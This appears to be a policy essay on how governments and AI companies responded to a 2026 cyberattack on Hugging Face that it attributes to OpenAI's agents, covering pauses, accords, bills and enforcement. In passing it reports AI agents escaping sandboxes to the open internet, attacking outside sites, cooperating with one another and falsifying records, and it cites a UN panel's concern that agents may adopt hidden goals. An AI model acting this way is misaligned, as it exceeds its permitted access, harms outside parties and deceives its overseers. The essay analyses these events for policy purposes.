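The cause of the Hugging Face attack was clear because OpenAI confirmed its agents' role within five days of Hugging Face's announcement. The other conditions were weaker. OpenAI's agents had also interfered with a German wiki and an Australian government health site, but the damage was small. AI has no body like the atomic energy agency. The UN scientific panel consists of 40 independent experts whose job is to assess evidence rather than negotiate. On 21 September, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, drew attention to a call for governments to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification.

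The two governments that matter most are the United States and China, and so far they have agreed mainly to keep talking. President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulation, according to El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms*. Days later he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. In November Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start. The two leaders also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed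 to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

These steps go further than governments' joint response in the first months after Three Mile Island, but fall far short of their response to Chernobyl. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected competition to hinder cooperation.

### What the companies changed

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at first (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The total later reached 1,386, according to *'Warning shots' for AI* by 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit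 that ranks loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem.

The letter asked for less than many headlines implied. It did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. They included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, who could slow their own companies without the US government's help. They answer that no company or country can slow the field alone. That is a reasonable argument about the field as a whole, but each company can also use it to justify carrying on until the others agree.

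In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources into safety work. The attack was only one reason for the slowdown. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI also had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might cross the company's own "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

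OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September, after another model reached the open internet. It promised to resume only once confident in its additional safeguards, and did not expect the pause to be its last, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. It ended the pause on 1 October. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

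OpenAI lost money and time through these decisions, so they are better evidence of concern than a signature. But OpenAI chose when to stop and when it was ready to restart, and it kept its public products running throughout. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company would not take itself "far off the frontier". A voluntary pause is likely to last only as long as a company can accept falling behind its rivals.

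### What Washington did

The federal government took its most forceful action of 2026 before the attack. In June it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own staff, until the government lifted the controls two weeks later. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, describe these controls and add that the government had also asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved in the attack. Officials could therefore act within days when they feared that people would misuse a model.

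After July, members of Congress mostly wrote letters. The leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee summoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a briefing. Thirty House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent the company 23 questions and called its reply "insufficient". On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI's decision to keep testing, which he called "reckless". That month Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that there was no consensus on legislation, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the November elections.

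Trump preferred what he called "self-policing". On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The accord is two pages long and creates no new legal requirement, though Trump called it "morally binding". He also planned a ten-person oversight board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the industry may get to set up its own standards body.

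On 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported the same deadlines on 6 December. The dates make the promises easier to check, but each company will still choose and pay its own auditor.

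The Federal Trade Commission has the legal power to enforce consumer protection law. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The Commission acted under existing law, as did California's attorney general when he sued OpenAI in November.

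| Response | Can anyone enforce it? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | No | No published plan for the tools it requested |
| OpenAI's training pauses | No | The August and September pauses are over |
| White House accord | No | First deadline on 31 December |
| Letters from members of Congress | Only if a committee issues subpoenas | Democrats promise hearings from January |
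| Federal bills | Yes, if they pass | None has passed |
| Federal Trade Commission probe | Yes, for evidence and testimony | Open, with executives called to testify |
| California's lawsuit | Yes, if the state wins | Filed on 16 November |
| American and Chinese "joint guardrails" | Unknown | No details published |

### Three bills and a missing clause

The AI Kill Switch Act, the fastest bill to follow OpenAI's disclosure, would not have covered the attack that made the bill newsworthy. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after the disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only incidents outside structured testing,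 and only systems that companies offer to others. The attack began in a test and mostly involved a model OpenAI had never released.

Later proposals are broader. Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three others: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The paper rates SAFE the strongest because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, test models before staff use them, and let officials limit how fast a company's models improve. SAFE is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

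Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Officials could issue emergency halt orders almost as soon as it became law, so the delay would affect the response to a visible crisis less than the slower work of testing and standards.

Passing it will be hard despite the Democrats' large victory in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto by Trump.

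Public opinion gives Congress a reason to try. A September poll cited by the Associated Press found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and a YouGov poll that month found that half were concerned that AI would end the human race. More than half of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, though that question did not separate fears about AI from anger over electricity bills. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local contests. A single poll can't show that the attack changed anyone's mind, because that would require asking the same question in the same way before and after July.

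### Why this incident and not the earlier ones

The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, written in August 2026, lists several earlier cases that gave similar warnings and led to very little. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful intrusions. The news made front pages, but Congress discussed it only in part of one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December and February, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. On 1 July the security company Sysdig described a ransomware operation that it believed AI had run from start to finish.

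The essay suggests that the July attack made a better story and that OpenAI, an authority, told the public it mattered. By contrast, Anthropic had reported its Mythos model's escape in a 244-page technical document, and little-known security firms had published the details of the Mexican case. This explanation is incomplete, because Anthropic itself announced the Chinese operation, and people still forgot it within weeks.

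Part of the difference is probably who was blamed. The Chinese and Mexican cases had human attackers, so officials could treat them as ordinary crime or espionage carried out with a new tool. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so only the company and its models were left to blame.

It also helped that Anthropic, Meta and the British government's testers all disclosed comparable incidents within about two weeks, which made it harder to call the attack a freak event. The outside investigators' report then revived the story at the end of August. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes how their findings on the agents' cooperation and falsified records renewed debate. If OpenAI had refused the investigators access, attention might have faded as it had after the Chinese operation.

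### How a response can go wrong

Policymakers can recognise a warning and still fix the wrong thing. The UN panel's brief, described in the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that the default interpretation of the OpenAI cyberattack is a failure of basic cybersecurity. The panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. A passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* explains that making a system more capable usually helps if it fails through incompetence, but can make the failure worse if it pursues the wrong goal.

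Much of the response has treated the attack as a cybersecurity problem. In August more than 100 companies signed a non-binding pledge on defence against AI-driven cyberattacks. Hugging Face's chief executive argued for open models without restrictions, because commercial models had refused to help his staff analyse the attack. Both ideas would help defenders without reducing an agent's tendency to attack.

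OpenAI's repeat of the test with its ordinary precautions suggests that better security is still worth having. But suppose a stronger sandbox stops 90% of the escape attempts that would once have succeeded, while new models try ten times as often. The number of escapes stays the same, and each one involves a more capable model.

Governments can also overreact to vivid events. Three Mile Island released little radiation, but it hardened opposition to nuclear power, and American utilities cancelled many planned reactors afterwards. Rising costs had already made some of those plans unviable. Coal supplied some of the electricity the reactors would have generated, and coal pollution has killed far more people than nuclear accidents. The public may also object more to deaths caused by self-driving cars than to those caused by human drivers, and so delay cars that would save lives on balance. In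 October, news coverage grouped the false homicide tip with a case in which Claude invented a hiking route that left a teenager stranded on a mountain near Vancouver. The hiker was in real danger, but a chatbot's bad directions are weak evidence of whether companies can control their agents.

The opposite error is to get used to disclosures. An incident that would have shocked people in June may get only a short paragraph of coverage by December, and a company's third pause may seem like routine maintenance. This is Vaughan's normalization of deviance across a whole society. Criteria written in advance offer some protection, because a committee that has already agreed to hold a hearing after any intrusion into an outside company doesn't need to be shocked into holding one.

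Punishing companies for incidents can lead them to hide what happened. As Platformer points out, OpenAI had no obligation to publish as much as it did. Suppose that admitting an incident costs a company $10 million, while hiding it costs nothing unless outsiders find out, which has a one-in-five chance. Hiding it is cheaper on average unless the penalty for concealment exceeds $50 million. If better outside monitoring raised the chance of discovery to one in two, a penalty above $20 million would be enough. Legislators can therefore encourage honesty by making concealment riskier, as well as by reducing penalties for companies that admit incidents.

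Companies have so far continued to disclose incidents. Anthropic published its October cases after Congress, state officials and the Federal Trade Commission had all taken an interest in such incidents, although nobody can count the ones that companies kept quiet. Legal pressure can also improve products. Platformer reports that Transluce, an AI evaluation laboratory, tested chatbots on 690,853 simulated users in distress. Current models from the leading developers never explicitly endorsed suicide, whereas some older ones had done so in 2–3% of cases. Platformer credits public concern and a series of lawsuits for the improvement, which came without a new federal law, but the simulation can't establish the cause.

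### The case against alarm

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". He means that the leading companies want rules so complicated that only they can comply, which would protect them from start-ups. Others, including Khlaaf, suspect the warnings are marketing. Several investors made similar complaints about the employees' letter.

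The suspicion is reasonable, because the companies do gain from some kinds of rule, but their interests are mixed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the accord and also backs a political fund that raised $140 million for the midterms to support AI-friendly legislation. Some proposals also wouldn't burden start-ups. The Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and had earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Readers also don't need to trust OpenAI's motives to accept the evidence about the attack, because Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and outside investigators read the transcripts.

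Trump objects that the United States can't slow down without falling behind China. That is a strong argument against a pause by one country, but a much weaker one against audits, incident reports or a secure sandbox, which take up a small part of a large company's budget. OpenAI's monitoring adds 20% to the computing costs of the models it covers, and a company can bear even that and still compete.

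The critics' strongest argument is against legislating in a hurry. The Kill Switch Act was ready within two days and would not have covered the attack. The broader bills took until the autumn and deal with testing and internal use, where most of the serious incidents happened.
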